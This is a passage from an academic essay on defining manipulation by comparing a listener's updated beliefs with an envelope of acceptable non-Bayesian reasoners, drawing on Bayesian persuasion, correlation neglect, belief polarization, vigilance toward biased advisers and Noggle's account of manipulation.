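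A skilled persuader leaves the listener barely convinced, which makes verdicts sensitive to small errors. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which a buyer thinks that one apple in three is good and will buy if the probability reaches a half. The seller calls every good apple "probably good", along with 49.9% of the bad ones, and sells about two-thirds of his stock. If the buyer had started at 0.32 instead of one-third, she would not have bought any. If the seller had applied the label to 50.1% of the bad apples, a Bayesian would have refused to buy, but the critical width would be only about 0.0005, so he would not count as manipulative under any realistic envelope.

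Yang and Zhang mainly study how hard it is to compute a sender's best policy against receivers like these. If the problem has many possible states and many actions, no efficient method finds the exact optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient methods exist when either number is small. An auditor applying the envelope has an easier task because she is judging one message and doesn't have to search through every policy the speaker might have adopted. She needs the Bayesian posterior, which may be hard to find in practice, and a list of the actions that come close enough to the best.

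### Two listeners, five measures

Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.01 and then hears a message with a likelihood ratio of 10. Her prior odds are 1 to 99, so a Bayesian would reach odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 0.09. This listener instead raises her prior odds to the power 0.5, which turns 1/99 into about 1/9.95. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of about 1, a probability of 0.50, which is 0.41 above the Bayesian's. An envelope that allows a gap of at most 0.2 in probability excludes her, but one that allows exponents as low as 0.5 admits her.

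In the opposite case, a second listener starts at 0.50 and hears weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. She overreacts with an exponent of 3, which gives odds of 1.73 and a probability of 0.63, where a Bayesian would reach 0.55. She falls within the probability limit but outside the exponent limit. The last row of the table assumes that each listener acts on the claim if she finds it more likely than not, and that the payoff is 1 for acting correctly and 0 otherwise.

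| Measure | Neglects the prior (0.50 instead of 0.09) | Overreacts to weak evidence (0.63 instead of 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in probability | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Error in the exponent | 0.5 | 2 |
| Payoff lost | 0.82 | 0 |

The exponents rank the two listeners in the opposite order from the other rows because they describe a habit, while the other rows describe one result. The second listener's habit is worse, which would show with stronger evidence. She would treat a message with a likelihood ratio of 10 as if the ratio were 1,000. The first listener's habit does no harm when her prior is 0.50, because odds of 1 raised to any exponent are still 1.

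Researchers can also learn little about a person's habits from her response to a single message, because one posterior can't determine two exponents. To decide whether she belongs to a Grether envelope, they have to observe her responses to several messages. The test doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on what the envelope's members would do.

For judging one message, a limit on log-odds seems the best default. The first boiler envelope already used one, because letting listeners overstate a likelihood ratio by a factor of two is the same as letting them err by 0.69 in log-odds. Under that limit, the most credulous listener in the table's first example would reach only 0.17. The limit would exclude the patient who moved from one in a thousand to one in ten, and it wouldn't loosen for claims that were improbable to begin with. It is somewhat too strict near certainty, where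 a Bayesian at 0.99 and a listener at 0.999 differ tenfold in their odds, though few decisions depend on the difference. It has a more serious weakness when the speaker gets more than one attempt.

### Drift over a conversation

If an envelope allows an error of only 0.1 in log-odds per message, a member may treat a worthless message as if it were about 10% more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Starting from a probability of 0.50, she moves to 0.525, which hardly anyone would call a failure of reasoning. But she can reach 0.88 after 20 worthless messages and 0.993 after 50, even though her response to each one passes a message-by-message test.

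Letting m stand for the whole conversation closes this gap, but an allowance of 0.1 is then too strict for long conversations, because a careful person who makes a slight mistake about each of 50 messages may well exceed it. One compromise is to let the allowance grow with the square root of the number of messages, which is how her total error typically grows if her mistakes are independent and equally likely to go either way. Fifty errors of 0.1 would then typically add up to about 0.7 rather than 5. An allowance of 0.7 would let her drift from 0.50 to 0.67, which leaves room for ordinary imprecision but excludes a listener whose errors all favour the speaker.

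Some failures lie in how a listener combines messages, so checking each update separately misses them, even with no allowance for departures from Bayes' rule. Suppose five websites reprint one laboratory report with a likelihood ratio of 2, and a shopper who starts at 0.30 counts it as five independent reports. Her belief rises to 0.46, 0.63, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.93. Each step is exactly what Bayes' rule requires for a new independent report. A Bayesian who knew that the articles were copies would have stopped at 0.46.

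Economists call this correlation neglect. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a sender who can use as many signals as she likes can make such a receiver hold any belief she wants, even a different one for each state of the world. Sending copies of one signal is enough if she wants the same belief in every state, but otherwise she needs more elaborate correlation.

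By comparison, the judge's belief ended at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to her prior of 0.3. A Bayesian's posteriors always average to her prior, so a speaker whose policy she understands can't raise her belief on average. Levy and colleagues showed in a 2018 version of the paper that the sender can shift the average in any direction if the listener neglects correlation.

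A receiver can be manipulated without misjudging any individual source. In the model in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021), campaigners can manipulate the beliefs of voters who understand how informative each political campaign is on its own but overlook the links between campaigns. Any test of a voter's reaction to each campaign separately would miss this manipulation.

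Correlation neglect also falls outside de Clippel and Zhang's family of systematic distortions. The Bayesian posterior is 0.46 whether the shopper sees one report or five copies of it, but she ends at 0.46 after one and 0.93 after five, so her belief isn't a function of the Bayesian posterior. An envelope that contains only systematic distortions, and applies them once to the whole conversation, therefore excludes correlation neglect. If it applies them after each message, the order and number of messages can matter again.

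An updating rule is divisible if a listener reaches the same belief whether she processes several signals together or one at a time. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the listener's rule is divisible if and only if there is no persuasion problem in which a sender gains from splitting up information. Grether's rule is divisible only if α = 1, regardless of the value of β.

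The reason is that a listener who neglects her prior does so again at every step. If the listener from the table, with a prior of 0.01 and an α of 0.5, receives messages that contain no evidence, each one halves her log-odds. Her belief rises to 0.09, then 0.24, 0.36, 0.43 and 0.46 after five messages. These messages can never push it past 0.50, but once it is close, even weak evidence is enough to convince her. In Kobayashi's version of the courtroom example, the prosecutor does better with two steps than with one whenever α is below 1.

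For long conversations, this is a strong argument for fixing α at 1 and letting only β vary. The members then react too strongly or too weakly to evidence, but empty messages don't change their beliefs, and a speaker can't gain by splitting one argument into ten. But many real people neglect base rates, and an envelope without such members would set a standard that those people don't meet.

Repetition can move people closer to the Bayesian answer. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who update too little. A listener who always moves halfway from her current belief to the Bayesian posterior goes from 0.30 to only 0.65 when she first hears conclusive proof. If the speaker repeats the proof twice, she reaches 0.83 and then 0.91. A Bayesian would reach 1 after the first message, so the repetition reduces her error. Comparing her final belief with the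 envelope's handles this case correctly, but a ban on repetition would not.

The prosecutor can also exploit her caution. After conclusive proof of innocence, a Bayesian judge puts the probability of guilt at 0, and nothing more the prosecutor says can help him. A conservative judge who started at 0.30 is still at 0.15, so he has a reason to keep talking. Azrieli and Das show that the sender's power over such receivers stays limited however long the sequence is, unlike his power over receivers with correlation neglect. Repetition moves both groups, so they may look similar to someone who observes only that, but an envelope could reasonably admit the first and exclude the second.

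Measuring losses instead of beliefs doesn't remove the problem of drift. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) considers a receiver who learns from experience how to respond to each kind of message. Such learners are commonly held to a standard called "no regret", which means that over many rounds the receiver's average payoff is about as good as if she had used the best fixed response to each message throughout. But some no-regret learners tend to choose whatever has the best record so far, and a sender who changes policy over time can sometimes do significantly better against them than against a perfect reasoner.

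A stricter standard, "no swap regret", does limit the sender. It requires that the receiver also couldn't have gained much by switching to a different action every time she chose a particular one. If she has no private information, the sender's advantage over what he could achieve with a perfect reasoner is at most proportional to her average swap regret, so it disappears as she learns. An envelope for repeated dealings should therefore examine the times when a listener did what the speaker wanted, because a good average over the whole relationship can include a long run of fair advice followed by a harmful deception.

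## Which prior, and how much trust in the speaker

Every distance in the previous section is measured from the Bayesian posterior, which depends on a prior and a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule hardly restricts either. In the water-filter example, the shopper went from 0.30 to 0.80 instead of 0.46, but the figure of 0.46 assumed that the pitch was only twice as likely if the filter worked as if it didn't. If she sincerely thought it was about 9.3 times as likely, 0.80 is the correct Bayesian posterior. If the members of the envelope share her opinion of salesmen, the pitch doesn't count as manipulation even when the envelope has zero width.

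The definition gives every member of the envelope the real person's prior and background information. It leaves open whether the person's views on how to read the message belong to that information or to the reasoning under test.

### How little Bayes' rule excludes

Economists have studied when a set of beliefs is too odd to be Bayesian under any reading of the evidence. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about what people expect to hear.

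The strictest assumption is that people know how often each message occurs. Their posteriors must then average to their prior, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. Suppose a salesman gives everyone the same pitch whether or not the filter works, and it raises every shopper's belief that the filter works from 0.30 to 0.80. The average posterior is 0.80 instead of 0.30, so these shoppers don't meet this requirement.

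A looser assumption is that people know which messages can occur but may be wrong about how common each one is. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that without restrictions on how subjects understand an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including apparent overconfidence. For a yes-or-no claim, their condition on beliefs is that some posteriors lie above the prior and some below, unless nobody moves at all. The shoppers still fail, because they all went up. But if one shopper in a hundred had ended at 0.29, they would all pass, because their updating would be consistent with having expected that discouraging experience about 98% of the time.

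*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi 2021), which compares these conditions, allows people to expect messages that never arrive. They need only have given some probability to whatever did happen. If there are finitely many possibilities and nobody had ruled any of them out, Bayes' rule then places no restriction on the posteriors. The proof adds an imaginary message. In the filter case, the shoppers could have thought there was a 3/8 chance of hearing the pitch and a 5/8 chance of hearing something that would prove the filter useless. Their expected posterior would then be 3/8 × 0.80 = 0.30, which equals their prior, so they would be coherent Bayesians who were wrong about what salesmen say.

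The other assumptions in *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) all make it easier to detect departures from Bayesian updating. There are a great many people, who share a prior, receive independent signals and use the same updating rule. The analyst sees their beliefs exactly, but not how they would have responded to other messages. Even so, the analyst can reject almost nothing except a belief that rises from exactly zero. When the belief is about a quantity with no upper limit, the paper also rules out posteriors that give much more weight to extreme values than the prior did, but neither restriction would detect a salesman's manipulation.

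Observing people's choices is no better. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers people who share beliefs and learn over time, and finds that Bayesian updating can't be tested from their choices alone, because any beliefs that explain the choices could have come from Bayes' rule.

An evaluator can restore some content by fixing the likelihoods before the persuasion starts. Shmaya and Yariv find that standard updating has testable implications when the experimental protocol limits what subjects can suppose, for instance by generating the information in front of them. An evaluator can also ask people in advance what they expect to hear. If the shoppers had said that any salesman would praise them whatever he was selling, they could hardly claim afterwards that the praise was strong evidence.

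Measuring these inputs can also change how we judge people's reasoning. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, notes that many studies had found voters biased towards their existing beliefs, but none had measured every input to Bayes' rule, so nobody knew how large the bias was. In Hill's own experiment on political facts, subjects learned as "cautious Bayesians".

### When Bayesians move apart

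In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with opposing views the same mixed evidence about whether capital punishment deters crime. Both sides became more convinced that they had been right. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) argues that this response need not be bad reasoning.

Two Bayesians can't move apart if they agree on the likelihoods, because the evidence then favours the same side for both of them. They can if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, such as who produced it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a model of this. A listener hears an official account of how a source works and trusts it only to a degree τ. The rest of her confidence goes to an alternative theory of her own:

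likelihood she uses = τ × official likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under her alternative theory

Suppose studies of deterrence have a stated accuracy of 80%, and two of them reach opposite conclusions. Someone who trusts both completely treats them as cancelling out. But suppose a supporter of capital punishment gives deterrence a probability of 0.70 and suspects that one study in five comes from researchers who would report no deterrent effect whatever they found. She therefore expects a study to find deterrence with probability 0.64 if deterrence is real and 0.16 if it isn't. One study each way then gives a likelihood ratio of (0.64 × 0.36) / (0.16 × 0.84), or about 1.7, and she moves up to 0.80. An opponent who starts at 0.30 with the opposite suspicion moves down to 0.20, so the same two studies push them further apart even though both follow Bayes' rule.

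This works only because the two people suspect different things. Noor and Yang show that if everyone held the same alternative theory, mixed evidence couldn't confirm each side in its own view. Once an audience believes that all hostile studies are fake, a speaker can show it balanced evidence and let it draw the conclusion he wants. If the envelope's members inherit the audience's suspicions, they draw that conclusion too, so the speaker can exploit those suspicions without triggering the test. The test is more likely to catch whoever planted the suspicion, if we judge that earlier message by what the audience believed before hearing it.

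### Suspicion of the speaker

Suspicion can also make listeners harder to move. In another of Noor and Yang's examples, the speaker is honest with probability τ and otherwise sends the favourable message regardless of the truth. The householder from the first section gave the engineer's advice a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If she thinks there is an even chance that he recommends a new boiler to everyone, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5, and her final probability is 27% instead of 43%.

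A listener with this kind of doubt always ends up with a belief between her prior and the posterior of someone who trusts the speaker completely. Adding wary members to an envelope therefore never changes a verdict, and neither does adding stubborn ones. The verdict depends on how trusting the most trusting member may be.

Doubt also makes the rarity of a message matter, which it doesn't under ordinary Bayesian updating. Noor and Yang compare a text asking for money from a relative with the same text from an acquaintance. Suppose a relative would ask 50% of the time when in need and 5% of the time otherwise, while an acquaintance would ask 1% and 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 10 in both cases. But if the recipient allows a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer, who would certainly ask, the ratio falls to 8.5 for the relative and 1.8 for the acquaintance. An evaluator who knows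 only the original ratio therefore can't tell how far a sensible person should update.

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model where such doubts come from. Their speaker cares partly about the listener and partly about himself:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

When λ is 1 the speaker is a pure altruist, and when it is 0 he is purely selfish. He chooses his words by predicting their effect on a naive listener, who takes them literally. A vigilant listener knows this and infers which rewards would have led a speaker with these motives to say what he said. In simulations with three options, each worth 0 or 1 to either party, a vigilant listener who hears a purely selfish speaker recommend an option doesn't change her beliefs. She believes an altruist even if he stands to gain. Between these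 extremes, the more the speaker would gain, the less she believes him, because his gain already explains the recommendation.

People seem to reason roughly this way. Oktar and colleagues first asked 77 adults about a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. When the recommender was a stranger, some ratings fell below neutral, as if the recommendation were a reason to avoid the card.

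*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* extends the model and tests it in two larger, preregistered experiments with adults in the United States. In the first, 626 participants judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medical treatment. Each person saw 16 cases, combining four advisers with four levels of incentive. For the credit card, the adviser's referral bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards.

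Participants trusted the advice less when the adviser's bonus was larger, and they trusted kinder advisers more. The bonus also mattered less when the adviser was kind. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.94 to 0.99 in the three scenarios, but a crude rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence fitted the overall ratings slightly better. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how much each increase in the bonus would matter for different advisers.

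The second experiment separated the two explanations by giving adviser and listener a shared interest. Its 555 participants learned, for example, that the card company splits the referral bonus equally between adviser and listener. A vigilant listener should now trust the advice more when the bonus is large, while the subtraction rule still predicts less trust. Participants trusted the advice more as the bonus grew. The model's correlation with average ratings was 0.96 in every scenario, and the subtraction rule's correlations were all negative. Reversing the rule would make it fit these results, but no single version fits both experiments.

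The model fit individuals less closely. It correlated positively with the answers of 85% of participants in the first experiment and 78% in the second, with average correlations of 0.60 and 0.41. The second experiment also excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that the rewards were shared, and everyone else had received an explanation. People who trusted every adviser far too much could still produce a high correlation if their ratings rose and fell in the right places. The experiments therefore don't show how close people come to the correct posterior, which is what an envelope's width measures.

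The experiments help decide who belongs in the envelope. The definition already requires members to use what the real person knows about the speaker. The experiments suggest this standard is fair, since ordinary people meet it when someone tells them what the speaker will earn. But real persuaders often hide their earnings. If a neighbour conceals a $1,000 bonus, a vigilant member who knows only what the listener knows believes him as readily as she does. Only a fully informed member, who knows about the bonus, would trust him less.

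### Messages about how to read the evidence

Some messages contain no new facts and only propose a way to interpret facts the listener already has. In a model by the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, the listener adopts the proposed interpretation if it makes those facts more probable than her own interpretation does. She then updates by Bayes' rule, so any fault lies in her earlier choice of interpretation.

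An investor thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a fund manager is skilled. She assumes that skilled managers have good years 70% of the time and unskilled ones 30%. The fund has had three bad years followed by three good ones. Her estimate stays at 0.30 because this record is equally probable whether or not he is skilled. The manager then says that he changed his strategy after the third year. He claims that any manager would have had a good year only 10% of the time under the old strategy, while under the new one a skilled manager has good years 90% of the time and an unskilled one still 30%. The record is about 19 times as probable under his account as under her original assumptions. If she adopts his account, the likelihood ratio in favor of skill becomes 27, and her probability that he is skilled rises to 0.92.

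A more careful Bayesian would also ask how plausible the story was before she looked at the record. Suppose she would have given it a 2% probability, and that the manager would have found some story to suit any record, so his telling it is no evidence for it. Its good fit to the record raises that probability to about 28%. She averages over the two interpretations and ends at 0.47. At a threshold of 0.50, only the first investor puts her money in.

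Many people behave like the first investor. In experiments by Aina and Schneider (2026), reported in *Weighting Models*, several models could explain the same data, and participants most often gave full weight to the one that fitted best. Some spread their weight over several models, as a Bayesian would, but often with a systematic bias. These biases frequently made people more certain whatever the data showed. A speaker who can choose an interpretation after seeing the facts can exploit this.

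Whether the envelope test flags the manager's message depends on when the likelihoods are fixed. If the envelope's members adopt the investor's reading after the message, they all end at 0.92 and the message passes. They should instead start from her reading before the message and treat the proposed interpretation as another claim to weigh. Honest explanations still pass under this rule. When a doctor tells a patient that most positive screening tests for a rare disease are false alarms, he changes how she interprets her result. But he would be unlikely to say so if it were false, so the envelope's members accept the explanation and become less worried, as she does.

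The weights may be hard to find. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, note that when information has several possible interpretations, people may handle the uncertainty in ways that an observer can't see directly. Few listeners could say whether they would have given the manager's story 2% or 10% in advance, but at 10% the careful investor would have reached 0.72 and invested.

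### Choosing a benchmark

The boiler example shows how much depends on the choice of prior and of trust in the speaker. The householder's prior that her boiler is failing is 20%, and advice from a typical engineer has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that this engineer recommends a new boiler to every customer, and that only 5% of boilers like hers are failing. After hearing his advice, one householder ends at 80% and another at 43%.

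| Benchmark | Bayesian ends at | Excess of the householder at 80% | Excess of the householder at 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own prior and her own reading of the advice | wherever she does | 0 | 0 |
| Her own prior and the advice of a typical engineer | 43% | 37 points | 0 |
| A calibrated prior and the advice of a typical engineer | 14% | 66 points | 29 points |
| Her own prior and this engineer's actual policy | 20% | 60 points | 23 points |

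Using a person's own prior respects honest differences of opinion, but it also excuses speakers who exploit a false belief that someone else planted. If an advertisement has already convinced the householder that her boiler is probably failing, a small, fair piece of evidence may be enough to make her buy.

A calibrated prior, which matches the real frequency of failing boilers, would expose that speaker but also flag honest ones. Suppose only one water filter in ten removes lead. The shopper who read a good laboratory report correctly went from 0.30 to 0.63 and bought the filter. A listener who started at 0.10 would have reached only 0.31, so this benchmark would count the report as manipulation. The shopper's mistake came from what she knew about filters, and better reasoning wouldn't have corrected it. Even ideal Bayesians aren't guaranteed to be calibrated. *Failure of Calibration is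 Typical* (2013) argues that they must be certain of success at some tasks even when they know that failure is typical among the possibilities they are considering.

Some people do think that rationality restricts priors. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that differences in priors aren't just differences in preferences, since calling an event unlikely isn't the same as caring less about how it turns out. If rational people must share a prior, the householder's unusual one could itself be a fault. But a common prior needn't be calibrated, so even this view doesn't justify holding her to the 5%.

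The message's true diagnostic value is how much more often speakers in general send it when the claim is true than when it is false. A test based on this value flags the householder who reached 80%, however sincerely she believes in engineers. It can also unfairly flag someone who has recently arrived from a country where engineers earn no commission and has good reason to trust their advice. And it misses influence that happens to produce the right amount of belief. If the second householder reached 43% only because the engineer wore an expensive suit, the table would not show it.

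An envelope could be based on the speaker's actual policy, which reveals the most about the speaker. This engineer's advice is worthless, so he has misled even the householder who reasoned perfectly, by 23 points. That is a reason to object to him, but her reasoning isn't at fault, so the envelope would be partly a test for deception. It would also miss some manipulation. A doctor might frighten patients into treatment, but only those who really need it. Anyone who knew his policy would accept the treatment as soon as he started frightening them, so the envelope wouldn't count him as manipulative, even if his patients respond only to the fear.

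Subtraction separates the two complaints. The householder's 80% is 60 points above the belief of a Bayesian who knows the engineer's actual policy. Of these points, 23 come from a reasonable but mistaken view of this engineer, and the other 37 come from overreacting to his advice. Only the 37 count as manipulation under the envelope definition. The best benchmark for manipulation combines the person's own prior with the interpretation of the message that her earlier information supported. Knowledge of the actual policy is better used for a separate check on whether the speaker was honest.

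The word "supported" causes the difficulty. The householder may insist that commission never affects what engineers say. If that opinion counts as part of her information, the benchmark rises to her level of trust and the excess disappears. If it counts as part of her reasoning, the evaluator needs a rule for when such an opinion is unreasonable, which Bayes' rule doesn't provide.

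## Envelopes built from stated reasoning norms

The second version of the envelope replaces the limit on distance from the Bayesian posterior with a list of reasoning norms. It includes every listener who follows them, however far her conclusion is from that posterior. Norms can be easier to defend than a numerical limit, because few people could say whether a good reasoner stays within 0.05 or 0.10 of the Bayesian answer, but most would agree that hearing the same advice twice isn't twice the evidence. A norm about trust might also exclude the householder who insists that commission never affects what engineers say.

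### Five candidate norms

The least demanding norm is coherence, which requires a listener's probabilities to be consistent with each other. She can't put the chance that her boiler is failing at 80% and the chance that it is sound at 40%, or think it more likely to be both failing and dangerous than to be failing. An evaluator can check this by asking her about several related claims. But the householder whom the engineer wore down to 80% still meets this norm, as long as she also lowers the chance that the boiler is sound to 20%.

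Another norm forbids predictable drift: the beliefs a person expects to hold later must average to the one she holds now, as a Bayesian's do. If a shopper gives a claim a probability of 0.30 but knows that an hour with a salesman always raises it to 0.80, something is wrong with either her present belief or her response to salesmen. Checking whether someone follows this norm takes many observations.

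A norm against double counting excludes the shopper who treated five reprints of a laboratory report as five reports. An evaluator could test for this error by showing people a report, then a copy labelled as a copy, and checking whether their beliefs move again. Zhao proposes in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* that the order in which information arrives shouldn't matter when the pieces neither reinforce nor contradict each other. An evaluator can test this norm by giving two groups the same facts in different orders.

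People should also give the same answer to equivalent descriptions, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, unless the choice of words gives them information. Evaluators would have to show each wording to a different group of patients, because a patient who saw both would probably notice that they match.

The last candidate is sensitivity to a source's reliability. An evaluator can keep the message fixed and change who sends it, as Oktar and colleagues did when they varied the referral bonus.

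The first four norms share a weakness. They compare a listener's beliefs or answers with one another but don't specify how far a particular message should move her. A patient who would accept the operation after either wording answers equivalent descriptions consistently, and so does one who would refuse after either. The envelope therefore contains someone who accepts, so the surgeon who says "90% survive" doesn't count as manipulating a patient who accepts only because of the wording.

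The engineer avoids the charge of manipulation in the same way. A different householder could go from 20% to 80% confident that her boiler is failing the first time he recommends a new one. She can obey all four norms if she thinks he is 16 times as likely to recommend one when the boiler is failing as when it isn't, expects to become less worried if he says it is fine, and ignores his repetitions. Because the envelope includes her, his visit as a whole doesn't count as manipulation of the householder he actually wore down. Consistency norms therefore exclude very little unless the likelihoods are specified, as was also true of Bayes' rule.

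The reliability norm could fix them, but it is hard to state. If it requires only that people trust more reliable sources more, a listener who goes to 95% after advice from an engineer on commission and 96% after advice from an independent one satisfies it. If it requires that advice from a typical engineer multiply the odds by exactly 3, the only permitted answer is 43%, and the envelope contains only a single Bayesian. A usable version would lie in between. It might let the advice multiply the odds by anything from 2 to 5, so that members of the envelope end between 33% and 56%.

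Ordinary people would probably violate any norm that set exactly how much evidence should change a belief. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They may still rank sources correctly, so a norm that required only the right ranking could admit them. But it would then also admit the overreaction that a salesman with little evidence depends on.

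### Testing for drift: movement and uncertainty

The norm against drift has an elegant test, which doesn't require the researcher to know what messages people received or what they should have concluded. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities for a person's changing belief in a yes-or-no claim:

movement = the sum of (new belief − old belief)² over all the changes

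uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the belief is 50%, and zero when the person is certain. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. If she changes her mind a great deal, she should on average become correspondingly more certain.

Their simplest example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and starts with a 25% belief that both will be heads. Half the time the first toss is tails, so her belief drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Her average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75), all of which is gone after the second toss.

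The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief changes from p to q,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian with belief p expects q to average p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Excess movement is positive when a belief above 50% falls or a belief below 50% rises, so people with excess movement return towards 50% more than they should.

One person's history of beliefs rarely proves that they are irrational. Augenblick and Rabin imagine Abigail, whose belief that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44%. Her movement is 0.21, while her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. A Bayesian who received a run of conflicting news could show the same erratic-looking pattern. Even in the coin example, half of all histories contain more movement than the initial uncertainty, because the two quantities have to match only on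 average.

Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit on belief movement within a single history. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, the chance that her movement exceeds 2.69 is at most 5%. Her belief would have to swing between 25% and 75% about eleven times to exceed that. They think the real limit is nearer 1.31. There is no similar lower limit, because a Bayesian's belief can climb to certainty in tiny steps, for example as a politician gets through each day of a campaign without a gaffe.

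With many independent histories, a researcher can test whether the average excess is zero. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that total movement should be at least 3. Counting observations isn't enough, because a hundred changes from 49.9% to 50.1% contain very little information. A person who starts at 50% and learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25, so the rule requires about a dozen such histories. Histories from a dozen voters who react to the same news don't qualify, because they aren't independent.

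Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if they were implausibly large. A forecaster whose real belief was 50% would have to report figures scattered across a range of nearly 50 points. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable habit. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid fluctuations.

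Overreaction and neglect of the prior both produce excess movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias can produce too little. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that when people neglect the prior, supportive evidence can weaken a belief. For example, under Grether's rule with an exponent of 0.5 on the prior odds, a person at 90% who hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 falls to 82%.

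The test has limited value for detecting manipulation. Excess movement shows that people reason badly on average or started with beliefs that didn't match the real chances, but it doesn't identify the message responsible. The test also misses some of the most obvious influence. The formula gives zero for any single change from exactly 50%, so a salesman could raise every undecided shopper to 75% in one step without creating any excess. If he moved every shopper from 30% to 70% in forty steps of one point, the excess would be only 0.004, which is all of their movement, because their uncertainty would end where it began.

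Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding drift towards one answer. In the salesman's case, it would be enough to compare the shoppers' average belief before and after. If he sells many products, and they work about as often as the shoppers expected, a rise in that average from 30% to 70% can't come from sound reasoning about good evidence. But honest evidence would also raise the average if more of the products worked than the shoppers had expected.

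Some listeners who fail a drift test still learn from evidence. *Divisible Updating* describes listeners who update an underlying "shadow" belief by Bayes' rule and then convert it into the belief they hold, which makes them over- or underreact to evidence. Their actual beliefs can drift predictably, but under fairly mild conditions they reach the truth as evidence accumulates, provided they understand the evidence correctly. An envelope that enforced the drift norm exactly would exclude them.

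### Ideals for desires and emotions, and who sets them

None of this helps with influence that changes what a person wants or feels without changing her probabilities. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator tries to move away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters most in it.

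In one of Noggle's cases, Jill is anxious about layoffs at work while she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her about her job so he can bully her into choosing his family. He tells her nothing new, so a measure of distance between beliefs may not detect the manipulation. An envelope with a norm about attention can flag it, because a listener who gave each fact only the weight it deserved wouldn't change her holiday plans because of the reminder.

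Noggle holds that some emotional appeals aren't manipulative. If someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight, he moves her towards the ideal and doesn't manipulate her. An envelope test gives the same result only if it compares the listener's final attitudes with those of the envelope's members. The members already give the suffering its proper weight, so the description doesn't move them, and a test that compared only how far people move would wrongly count it as manipulation.

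Someone has to decide what the ideals require, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that people can disagree about the general norms or about how shared norms apply to a particular case. For example, two people may both think that emotions should be appropriate but differ over whether a cancelled picnic calls for anger or only regret.

Noggle considers three standards: objective ideals, the ideals of the person being influenced, and the influencer's own view of what is ideal for that person. He chooses the influencer's view, partly because lying works the same way. A speaker lies if he asserts what he doesn't believe, whether or not it is true. Noggle also wants people to be able to tell when they are manipulating, since there is little point in forbidding an act they can't recognise.

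This choice has some uncomfortable results. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, although he may be doing something worse. Werner imagines a racist school principal who believes that submission is ideal for a student and talks down to her so that she will stop thinking clearly. He also imagines Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state of other people is whatever serves Egon. On Werner's reading of the account, the principal may not be manipulating his student, and Egon can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit.

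The influencer's ideals wouldn't suit an envelope, because an envelope classifies influence by listeners and not by motives. Klenk also objects that Noggle's focus on intention fails to classify influence that comes from an AI system itself, if the system has no intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, while Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

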